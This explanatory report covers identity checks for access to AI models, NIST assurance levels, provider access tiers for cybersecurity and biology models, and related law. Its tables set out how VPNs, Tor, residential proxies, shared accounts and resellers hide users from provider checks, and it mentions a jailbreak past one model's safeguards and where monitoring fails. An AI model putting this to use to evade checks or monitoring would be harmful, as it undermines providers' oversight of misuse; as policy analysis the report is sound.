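# Identity checks for AI access and the tools people use to stay anonymous

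## What does an identity check reveal, and what do anonymity tools hide?

In an identity check for AI access, a company that runs an AI model establishes who a user is, or some fact about the user, before opening part of its service. A gated capability is a model, feature or kind of answer that is available only after the check. An identity tier is the level of access that opens after a check of a stated strength. The practice borrows from banking, where governments require banks to establish who a customer is before serving them and to watch for misuse afterwards, a duty called know your customer (KYC). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now ask some users for a government document and a live selfie.

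Many people reach the same models through tools that hide something about the user. Some want to misuse a model. Others live under a government that watches internet traffic, or don't want to show a software company their passport. Whether a tool defeats a check depends on whether it hides the information the check relies on.

### What one request reveals

Suppose a biologist writes a short program that asks a model a question through the provider's API, the interface that software uses to send requests to the model. The program sends the question with a secret key that ties the request to the biologist's account.

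A connection includes a network address (IP address) because the provider needs somewhere to send the answer. The address identifies an internet company and an approximate location. OpenAI logs it with the date and time of each request and uses it to work out the general area a device is in, according to the company's *US privacy policy* (2026). Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, gave more detail about what arrives with the address, listing the internet provider or mobile operator, the time zone setting and several kinds of device identifier.

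Someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser or an app reveals the device's name, operating system and identifiers to the provider. A program that calls the API usually reveals little more than the name and version of the software library it uses. If the program runs on a rented server, both the IP address and the device belong to a data centre. When the provider gets several of these details, it can compare them. For example, an IP address in Frankfurt combined with a clock set to Shanghai time suggests that the user is connecting through a VPN or proxy.

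For each account, OpenAI collects a name, contact details, a date of birth, payment information and a transaction history, and Anthropic also listed a phone number. A phone number or bank card is harder to invent than a name, because a phone company or bank issues it and has often already checked the customer's identity. Account records also include when the owner logs in, which features they use and what they pay for. OpenAI may keep the data of accounts it has banned to protect its services from further abuse.

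Prompts alone can identify a person. A question about one unpublished protein may point to a single laboratory, and people paste in emails and code with names on them. API traffic is covered by different terms from the chat app. OpenAI's privacy policy excludes content that the company processes for API customers, and separate agreements govern that content. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls available while a model is in use, found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can have their content excluded or have no data retained. Google's standard period is 90 days.

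An identity document links a legal name to a particular face, a link the other layers only suggest. Under the version of Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, as recorded by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic may collect different data depending on the method. This can include an image of the document, the number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, a template of the user's facial geometry (measurements that software can compare) and the result of the check. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, these changes apply to consumer accounts, not to the developer platform, where API customers sign up. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic can open those records when needed, such as for an appeal, but does not copy the images.

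Much of this changes if the biologist uses another company's app that runs on the same model. The provider then receives the app company's server address, API key and payment, and the only thing it receives from the biologist is the prompt. Many ordinary products work this way.

### From a document to a person

The usual reference for identity checks is SP 800-63, a set of guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) released the current version, SP 800-63-4, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. It wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies, but private companies may also adopt them.

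The enrolment volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides an identity check into three steps. The checker first collects enough evidence to distinguish the applicant from everyone else the service deals with. It then validates the evidence by confirming that the document is genuine and that its details agree with the records of the issuer or another credible source. Finally, it matches the evidence to the live applicant, for example by comparing the portrait on a licence with a selfie. A forged passport that carries the forger's own photograph should fail at validation, and a stolen one should fail at the match. NIST uses "verification" only for the match and calls the whole procedure "identity proofing". AI companies call the whole procedure "identity verification", which is the more common usage.

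Temoshok and colleagues sort identity documents into three strengths. A phone account, a bank account or a student card is "fair" evidence. A physical driver's licence is "strong". "Superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip or a mobile driver's licence, contains data that the issuer has digitally signed, so a computer can detect any alteration. If the checker cannot test the signature, the document may count only as strong. The strength and number of documents, and how the checker matches them to the applicant, determine the identity assurance level (IAL).

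| Level | Evidence | Match to the applicant | Setting | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None required | None | Any | None |
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Returning a code or the value of a tiny payment, logging in to a related account, or a face comparison | Remote or on site | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
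| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Similar methods with stricter rules; in remote checks, for every piece presented | Remote or on site | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, basic social engineering |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | Comparison of the face or another biometric with the strongest piece; the checker also keeps a biometric sample | On site, with a trained agent attending in person or through a kiosk | Advanced forgery, theft and social engineering |

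Answers to quiz questions about a person's past, such as a former address, do not count as a match at any level. For remote checks, NIST requires the checker to examine the connection for warning signs such as blocklisted proxies and IP addresses. It also recommends device fingerprinting, which builds an identifier from a device's hardware and software characteristics.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* asks individuals for one original, physical government ID and, in some cases, a selfie. Anthropic asks for much the same. Neither company's help page names a NIST level. Going by the number of documents alone, one photographed licence is enough for IAL1 but not IAL2, and the same is true of a passport unless the software reads the signed data on its chip. A company could supply the missing evidence by confirming the customer's phone account, though neither help page mentions this. Both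 companies refuse mobile driver's licences and other digital IDs, even though NIST puts these in its strongest class. They probably refuse them because both systems work from camera images, and a picture of a phone screen proves very little.

An identity check at any level ties a person to an account on one day. After that, anyone who has the account's key can make API requests. Repeating the check for each request is hardly practical. Ansari observes that customers who rent computing power to train models are large and identifiable and run long jobs, whereas KYC for the use of models has to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

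### What each tool hides

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through its own server, so the AI provider records the server's address instead of the user's. The user's device encrypts the traffic as far as that server, so the user's internet company can tell only that the user has connected to a VPN. The VPN operator can see both the user's address and the destination, but not the prompts, because the connection to the AI provider is encrypted separately. Many operators promise to keep no logs. According to Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*, a service with such a policy may still collect connection time stamps, and services that record nothing are very rare, if they exist.

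Tor divides the user's trust among three volunteers, who each run a relay. The user's software wraps each message in layers of encryption and sends it through the three relays, each of which removes one layer. The first relay's operator can see the user's address but not the destination, and the last relay's operator can see the destination but not the user's address. The AI provider records the last relay's address and can usually tell that the visitor is using Tor, because lists of these addresses are public. Tor Browser also makes its users' devices look alike, but a separate program calling the API does not get this protection.

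A residential proxy works similarly but sends traffic through an ordinary household's connection, so the provider records what looks like a home user. Proxy companies obtain these connections from people who rent them out, from apps whose users may not realise what they have agreed to, and sometimes from infected devices. The proxy company can see its customer's address, but the household generally doesn't know who is using its connection.

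People can share an account without special technology by using the same login or key, as when the biologist gives a key to every student in the laboratory. The provider can still see each person's address and device, but the only name it has is that of the person who opened the account. If that person passed an identity check, the result applies to everyone who uses the account.

An access reseller pools accounts, sells customers its own keys and forwards their requests from its servers. The provider records those servers and whatever names the pooled accounts are registered under. The reseller can read every prompt and answer, and customers have to trust it about which model produced the answer. *KBF* (2026) introduced a test that uses factual questions near the edge of what a model knows and compares a service's answers with those of the genuine model. Seven of the 28 resold services audited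 in the paper did not match the model they advertised, and the mismatches clustered on expensive Claude models. In controlled trials, the test had caught all 155 substitutions without a false alarm, so the mismatches are unlikely to be due to chance, but 28 services are too few to estimate a rate for the whole trade.

The table shows what the AI provider receives when someone uses each tool, and who can see what the provider cannot.

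| Tool | Network address | Device | Phone and payment | Identity document | Account history | Prompts | Who can see what the provider cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Hidden behind the VPN's server | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | The VPN operator sees the user's address |
| Tor | Hidden behind the last relay | Blurred in Tor Browser, otherwise visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | The first relay's operator sees the user's address, but not the destination |
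| Residential proxy | Hidden behind a household | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | The proxy company sees the user's address |
| Shared account | Visible, among those of other users | Visible, among those of other users | The account holder's | The account holder's | Mixed with other users' | Visible, with no name of their own | The account holder usually knows who the users are |
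| Access reseller | Hidden behind the reseller's server | Hidden | Those behind the pooled account | That of whoever opened the pooled account | Mixed with other customers' | Visible, with no name of their own | The reseller sees the customer's address, payment and prompts |

Tor, VPNs and residential proxies hide where a user connects from, while shared and resold accounts hide who the user is. A biologist who has shown the provider a passport and then connects through Tor hides only their location from the provider, because the key sent with every request identifies their named account. Tor also hides the visit from the biologist's employer, internet company or government, which is all many users want. A reseller's customer can connect from home without a VPN and still be unknown to the provider. If the provider demands a passport for the pooled account, it gets somebody else's. A person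 who buys resold access through Tor also hides their IP address from the reseller.

Nothing in the table hides the prompts from the provider, since the model has to process them. To hide those too, a user has to run a model elsewhere. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training, and run it on their own hardware. The developer does not have to grant permission and receives no request, so none of the layers above exists. Displacement occurs when a blocked user moves to such a model, or to another company's service, and gets an equivalent capability there.

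### What a provider can do with an identity

Identification serves five purposes, not all of which need the same information. One is to exclude people on a list, such as those under government sanctions. This requires a legal name and usually a date of birth, and the provider has to validate both because a listed person is unlikely to give the real ones. OpenAI says its review of businesses may include compliance or risk screening. A listed person can avoid this screening completely by buying resold access, since they never go through the check themselves.

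A provider may also want its bans to last. Without an identity check, a banned user may be able to return in five minutes with a new email address. Requiring documents makes this harder, because most people own only a few government IDs and have one face. OpenAI allows an individual to verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. To enforce a ban, the provider needs to recognise a returning user but does not need to know their name.

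Linking one person's accounts is useful even when nobody has been banned, because a user who splits a suspicious job among twenty accounts may look harmless in each one. If a service allows several accounts per person, Temoshok and colleagues require it to keep a map of all the accounts that share a government identifier or the same core personal details. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, benefits from many accounts because it needs a great many answers. It doesn't require a break-in, because a model's functionality leaks through ordinary API access, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 (cited in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, 2026).

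Traceability can deter people, who may decide not to send a request if they expect the provider to be able to link it to their name. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of changing the rate at which a dam releases water, an action for which someone must be accountable. But a name is of little use here without a record of what the person did. Ansari rated the combination of authenticated accounts and traceable logs as deployable today at all four vendors in the survey, while stressing that it is less than full KYC. Ansari judged it adequate for two of twelve pairings of an adversary's role and skill, partial for two, inadequate for two and not applicable to the other six. These are largely one researcher's judgements (a second rater checked readiness ratings for only seven of the survey's twenty mechanisms), but the weakness is easy to see, because logs expire. After 30 days, OpenAI may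 still know who a customer is but be unable to show what they asked.

The remaining purpose is to check eligibility, such as whether the user is an adult, lives in a country the company serves, or works for a security team that has a reason to test attacks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives eligibility as the reason for requesting a government ID. Often the company doesn't need the user's name, and an anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is, could in principle be enough. In other cases even an ID is not enough, since a passport proves age and nationality but not profession. OpenAI describes verification as only "one part of access eligibility", with separate review or approval for some products. NIST's guidelines don't cover decisions about who is entitled to a service.

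A verified identity does not show intent. Someone with a valid passport and a clean record passes the check whatever they are planning, while a conscientious researcher whose passport expired last month fails it. Anthropic's help page lists repeated violations of its rules as one reason users may lose their accounts after verifying. A provider can learn about intent mostly from a user's prompts and account history, which it has with or without an identity check.

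## Which AI models and features now require proof of identity?

In late 2026, most people can use a leading AI model without showing an identity document. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell powerful general-purpose models to ordinary paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identity documents mainly when a customer wants a model that refuses fewer requests, usually for work in cybersecurity or biology. The rules change quickly. Since May, OpenAI has renamed its cybersecurity programme and changed its access levels, and in October Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three.

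### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first identity check for developers, Verified Organization, in April 2025. To use the newest models through the API, developers had to show a government ID, and each ID could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. An analyst at the research firm Forrester guessed, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, that OpenAI wanted to keep out developers from hostile countries, enforce usage limits, protect its models from copying and link real names to prompts that had got past its safeguards.

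OpenAI has broadened its check and, depending on the product, may now ask for an identity check, a business check or both. In a business check, it can compare a company's legal name, address and registration number with official records. The 90-day interval no longer applies, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the models that require verification, so developers find out from a prompt or a notice. Those who fail verification keep the access they already had.

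A separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, covers computer security, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. In May 2026 it had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with one example. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software, to check that a repair has worked. With ordinary GPT-5.5, either a filter blocks the request or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. A verified defender using the same model gets the demonstration. If the user then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for a verified defender and suggests ways to check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, builds the tool for the live test and tries it on a local test service.

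OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It did not intend the model to be much more capable, or expect it to do better on every security test. Customers who passed the stricter check therefore got permission to use abilities the ordinary model already had.

From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, to keep thieves out of verified accounts. This setting requires sign-in methods that a fake login page cannot capture. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had this protection. OpenAI later began requiring a physical security key as well. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as September 1, but OpenAI now lists October 1. The key must store a login secret that cannot be copied off it, so a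 passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count. This probably makes verified accounts harder to share as well as to steal. Individuals who turn the protection off can lose access and must verify their identity again to regain it.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and has two levels above the standard one, Blue and Red. What they unlock depends on the model.

| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
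|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
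| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass the identity check and own a security key. An independent researcher who qualifies gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but no change on GPT-6 Astra or any of the 6.1 and 6.2 models. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and that Blue users would follow. Three months later, it is still working on access for Blue users.

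OpenAI is cautious about Astra because it is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The model is still on general sale. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paid ChatGPT plans and API developers to follow within days. For ordinary customers, OpenAI relies on safeguards to prevent misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, in effect assigning them a tier below the standard one.

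GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest rules. OpenAI approves organisations for it one by one and accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Someone who stole an organisation's API key would also have to send requests from one of those addresses.

OpenAI's three biology programmes are all for organisations, so an individual biologist has no obvious way to get access through them, even with proof of identity. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate life-science work, and asks about the organisation and its plans. A specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The third programme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access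 Program*, gives less restricted access to select institutions that already have service agreements, and OpenAI judges them partly on their biosafety and security controls.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an identity document and a selfie in April 2026. Anthropic says a prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities (which it does not name), during routine checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. It has since added a business check, which requires a company's registration number and the applicant's ID. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page warned that users might lose their accounts after verifying if they were under 18 or had signed up from a country that Claude doesn't serve.

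On ID checks, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy only describes what the company may collect when it runs one. News of the policy still led some people to expect checks for everyone. Techyon's *Anthropic to Implement Identity Verification for Specific Model Capabilities* called verification "mandatory" for certain capabilities from July 8, while PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) described the checks as applying to certain consumer uses.

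The more important division is between two versions of Anthropic's strongest model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Mythos answers more freely in cybersecurity and biology, and customers have to apply for it. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A customer who shows no ID therefore loses very little capability outside the restricted areas.

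Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the previous Fable could search for flaws in software but could not develop ways to exploit them. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, which left researchers in those fields with the less capable Opus models. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme that Anthropic developed with the US government.

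In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing an early version of Mythos with selected organisations that protect important software, under the name *Project Glasswing* (2026). It released Mythos 5 to a small group in June but soon had to withdraw it under a US export-control order, which has since been lifted. On October 6 it opened a three-tier programme to applications and moved the Glasswing members to the highest tier.

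Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the requirements for each tier. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. Individuals apply by describing their work and presenting a physical photo ID, and they may also need to take a selfie. They can expect an answer in about two days. Every tier includes Mythos, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and an acceptable ID can get it, even though Anthropic's product page describes it as a model for "vetted organizations".

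Red Team Access allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. A security firm can qualify with one public credential, such as a recent credit in the international CVE catalogue for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements are better evidence of an applicant's purpose than a passport, and a shell company set up last month would struggle to meet them.

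Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target for how long the review takes. It forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic verifies an organisation and the person who applies for it, but largely relies on the organisation to verify everyone else. A company with Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on a Team plan every member gets access automatically. The two higher tiers have limits of 75 and 25 users, and organisations must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys, which are easy to pass around. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days until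 December 15, 2026. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off.

### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Google restricts its newest models mostly by releasing them to defenders first. Its Fairwind Program is for "high-priority defenders", and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies as examples. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds trusted Google Cloud customers and security firms. Google chooses organisations for the work they do, and checks on individuals' identity seem to play little part.

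Cyber defenders' head start on a new model can be short. On October 29, 2026, only they could use Gemini 4 Carbon (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Twelve days later, Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced a month before Carbon, also went to Fairwind members first. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that Google had set no date for a wider release and had designed Argon to refuse requests that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders can get it without these guardrails. Fairwind members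 therefore get early access and a more permissive model, and only the first advantage ends when Google releases a model to everyone.

It is unclear whether xAI, which makes Grok, requires an identity document for any of its models. The company has no well-known counterpart to Daybreak or Fairwind.

Chinese phone companies have to register their customers under their real names. Someone who opens an AI account with a Chinese phone number is therefore traceable even if the AI company never asks for an identity document. However, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released its main models with open weights, so people can run them without an identity check.

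### Access through cloud platforms and other companies

Many businesses use these models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The cloud company handles login and billing, so the AI provider may know little about the customer. According to the news site Botcrawl, when OpenAI introduced an earlier cyber model in April 2026, it warned that it might limit access through third-party platforms because it had less direct visibility there into the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

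Cloud companies could check customers' identities themselves. Ansari notes that researchers have already proposed this for customers who rent computing power to train models, and that the same companies also run finished models. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic still decide who gets access. OpenAI approves every Daybreak customer on Bedrock, where Blue applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and Red to GPT-5.6 Cyber. Both models are older than the ones OpenAI offers directly.

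A cloud customer who wants one of Anthropic's security tiers opens an Anthropic account, proves control of the cloud account by running a command in it, links the two accounts and then applies to Anthropic as usual. The cloud platform then provides the access that Anthropic has approved. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review the warnings that automated safety systems produce, but Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet allow this. For now, only Bedrock customers that Anthropic has exempted from its data retention rules can join.

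Both providers also restrict what approved customers can do for others. OpenAI forbids them to resell Daybreak access, pass it on or build it into a product for outside users. Anthropic allows some services if it approves each one separately. A security firm's staff may use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over finished work that they have reviewed. A company may also sell a defensive product that runs on Claude if its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers write their own prompts.

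An aggregator, which sells access to many companies' models through one account, is that kind of product, so it can't simply pass a security tier on to its customers. Anthropic lets users of some third-party platforms apply for the two lower tiers, but only through its own portal, where they have to link their platform account. None of this applies to people who use a generally available model through an aggregator, since they normally have no account with the provider.

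### Limits on zero data retention

Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want these agreements because they have legal duties to protect the information they handle. But deleting the data also removes the evidence a provider would use to spot misuse spread over several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they look like preparation for an attack. A filter that examines one request and then discards it can't detect this pattern.

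Since releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all Fable and Mythos prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule applies on every cloud platform that offers the models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. In a risk report that Axios quoted, the company said that it expected the decision to be unpopular and that the decision could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

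Stolen accounts are another reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes cases in which attackers used credentials stolen from business customers. Such intrusions are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, because the intruder is logged in as a vetted company.

OpenAI chose to keep offering zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company previewed in August. The customer stores its prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity but does not see the text, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The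 customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal. OpenAI grants Daybreak approval and zero retention separately. A project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention must have Private Safety Processing set up.

In September, Anthropic announced something similar called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review any warnings. It was not generally available at the start of December. Until it is, some businesses can use Fable with zero retention for internal work, and customers in the security programme who already had an exemption can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2.

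These systems work well for catching a thief or a rogue employee, since the customer wants to catch them too. They are weaker when the organisation itself is the attacker, especially if its staff review the warnings. A provider that gives up the ability to see prompts therefore has more reason to check carefully who the customer is. Individuals mostly can't choose to keep their prompts private in this way, because OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, and Anthropic's exemptions are for businesses.

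### Checks in force at the start of December 2026

| Capability | Check required | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| General use of Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, or of GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT | An account, often a paid one. Anthropic asks some users for an ID and selfie | The provider. Persona collects the documents for Anthropic |
| OpenAI products and API models marked for verification | Government ID and sometimes a selfie, business records, or both | OpenAI |
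| Fewer security refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Daybreak Blue) | Individuals: ID check, age 18 or over, paid plan and security key. Organisations: review of the organisation and its intended use | OpenAI |
| Fewer security refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber (Daybreak Red) | Organisations only, with a stricter review | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red, a separate approval and a list of permitted network addresses | OpenAI |
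| OpenAI's less restricted biology access and GPT-Rosalind | Organisations only, with a review that can cover intended use, governance and biosafety | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.2 for defensive security work | ID and possibly a selfie, plus business registration for organisations | Persona collects the documents and Anthropic decides |
| Mythos 5.2 for authorised attacks | As above for organisations, plus proof of professional security work and background checks on staff | Anthropic, with the employer responsible for background checks |
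| Mythos 5.2 for testing critical infrastructure | As above, plus proof of authority to test such systems | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Mythos 5.2 for biology | Application to the Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, which developed the access programme with the US government |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selection for the Fairwind Program | Google |
| Downloaded open-weight models | None | Nobody |

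## What does the law require AI providers to know about their users?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run nearly all of their identity checks by choice. No US federal law generally requires an AI company to find out who its users are. Sanctions law forbids American companies from serving certain people and organisations, but it doesn't specify how a company should recognise them.

Governments have made or proposed rules that require different facts about users. Customer identification rules for computing providers cover customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Export controls can depend on a user's nationality. An age check only has to establish that someone is an adult, while a real-name rule like China's applies to everybody. A company that complies with one of these rules may have none of the information it needs for another. For example, a bank's confirmation that a customer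 is over 18 doesn't establish their citizenship.

### Companies that rent out computing power

The best-known proposal for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI would apply to the cloud companies that own the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to identify any customer who rents enough computing power to develop a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can do. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it as the technology changed. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

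Egan and Heim were partly trying to close a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage in controlling rented chips, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Their scheme would not cover ordinary users of AI, because someone who asks a chatbot a question is using a model that another company has already trained, not renting chips.

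In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered many more customers. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented. They would have had to record these customers' names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and IP addresses, as well as the real owners of any company that opened an account. They would also have had to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones were foreign. A separate part of the rule would have required them to tell the department when a foreign customer's order could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

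The proposed rule covered services that let customers run software they choose, such as a rented server on which a customer installs an open-weight model. It doesn't seem to have covered sending prompts to Claude or ChatGPT, because customers of a hosted model don't install anything.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the proposal's part on AI training. The part on identifying customers rests on an order Trump signed in 2021, so the department could presumably still finalize it.

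Commerce returned to rented chips in November 2026, with a rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop people from getting round chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a 2023 rule had already banned the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but had not made clear whether the ban covered renting them out. BIS now says the ban always covered rentals.

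The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 Nvidia H100 chips), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

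Suppliers have to look into the data centre's customers to show that they didn't know of a forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of the centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

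Katten also points out that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. An AI company that rents chips in Singapore and uses them to serve a very large Chinese business might therefore have to tell the data centre about that business. Even then, the disclosure would concern the business's headquarters and owners, and the rule wouldn't require anyone involved to find out who typed a prompt.

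### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

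The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is only Anthropic's account, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had issued the directive.

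Restricting access by nationality was odd, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The reason is probably that export controls apply when controlled technology leaves the country or when a foreign person receives it inside the country, which legally counts as a "deemed export". They give the government no obvious power over an American who uses an American product at home.

Anthropic said that it shut everyone out to ensure compliance, but did not explain why it couldn't exclude only foreigners. It probably didn't know which customers were foreigners. For most customers it had an IP address, contact details and perhaps a payment card, which show at best where someone is and where they bank. A VPN can make the location wrong, but even an accurate location wouldn't have identified the foreigners, because many of them live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. A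 French engineer in Boston, for example, may share an office connection with her American colleagues.

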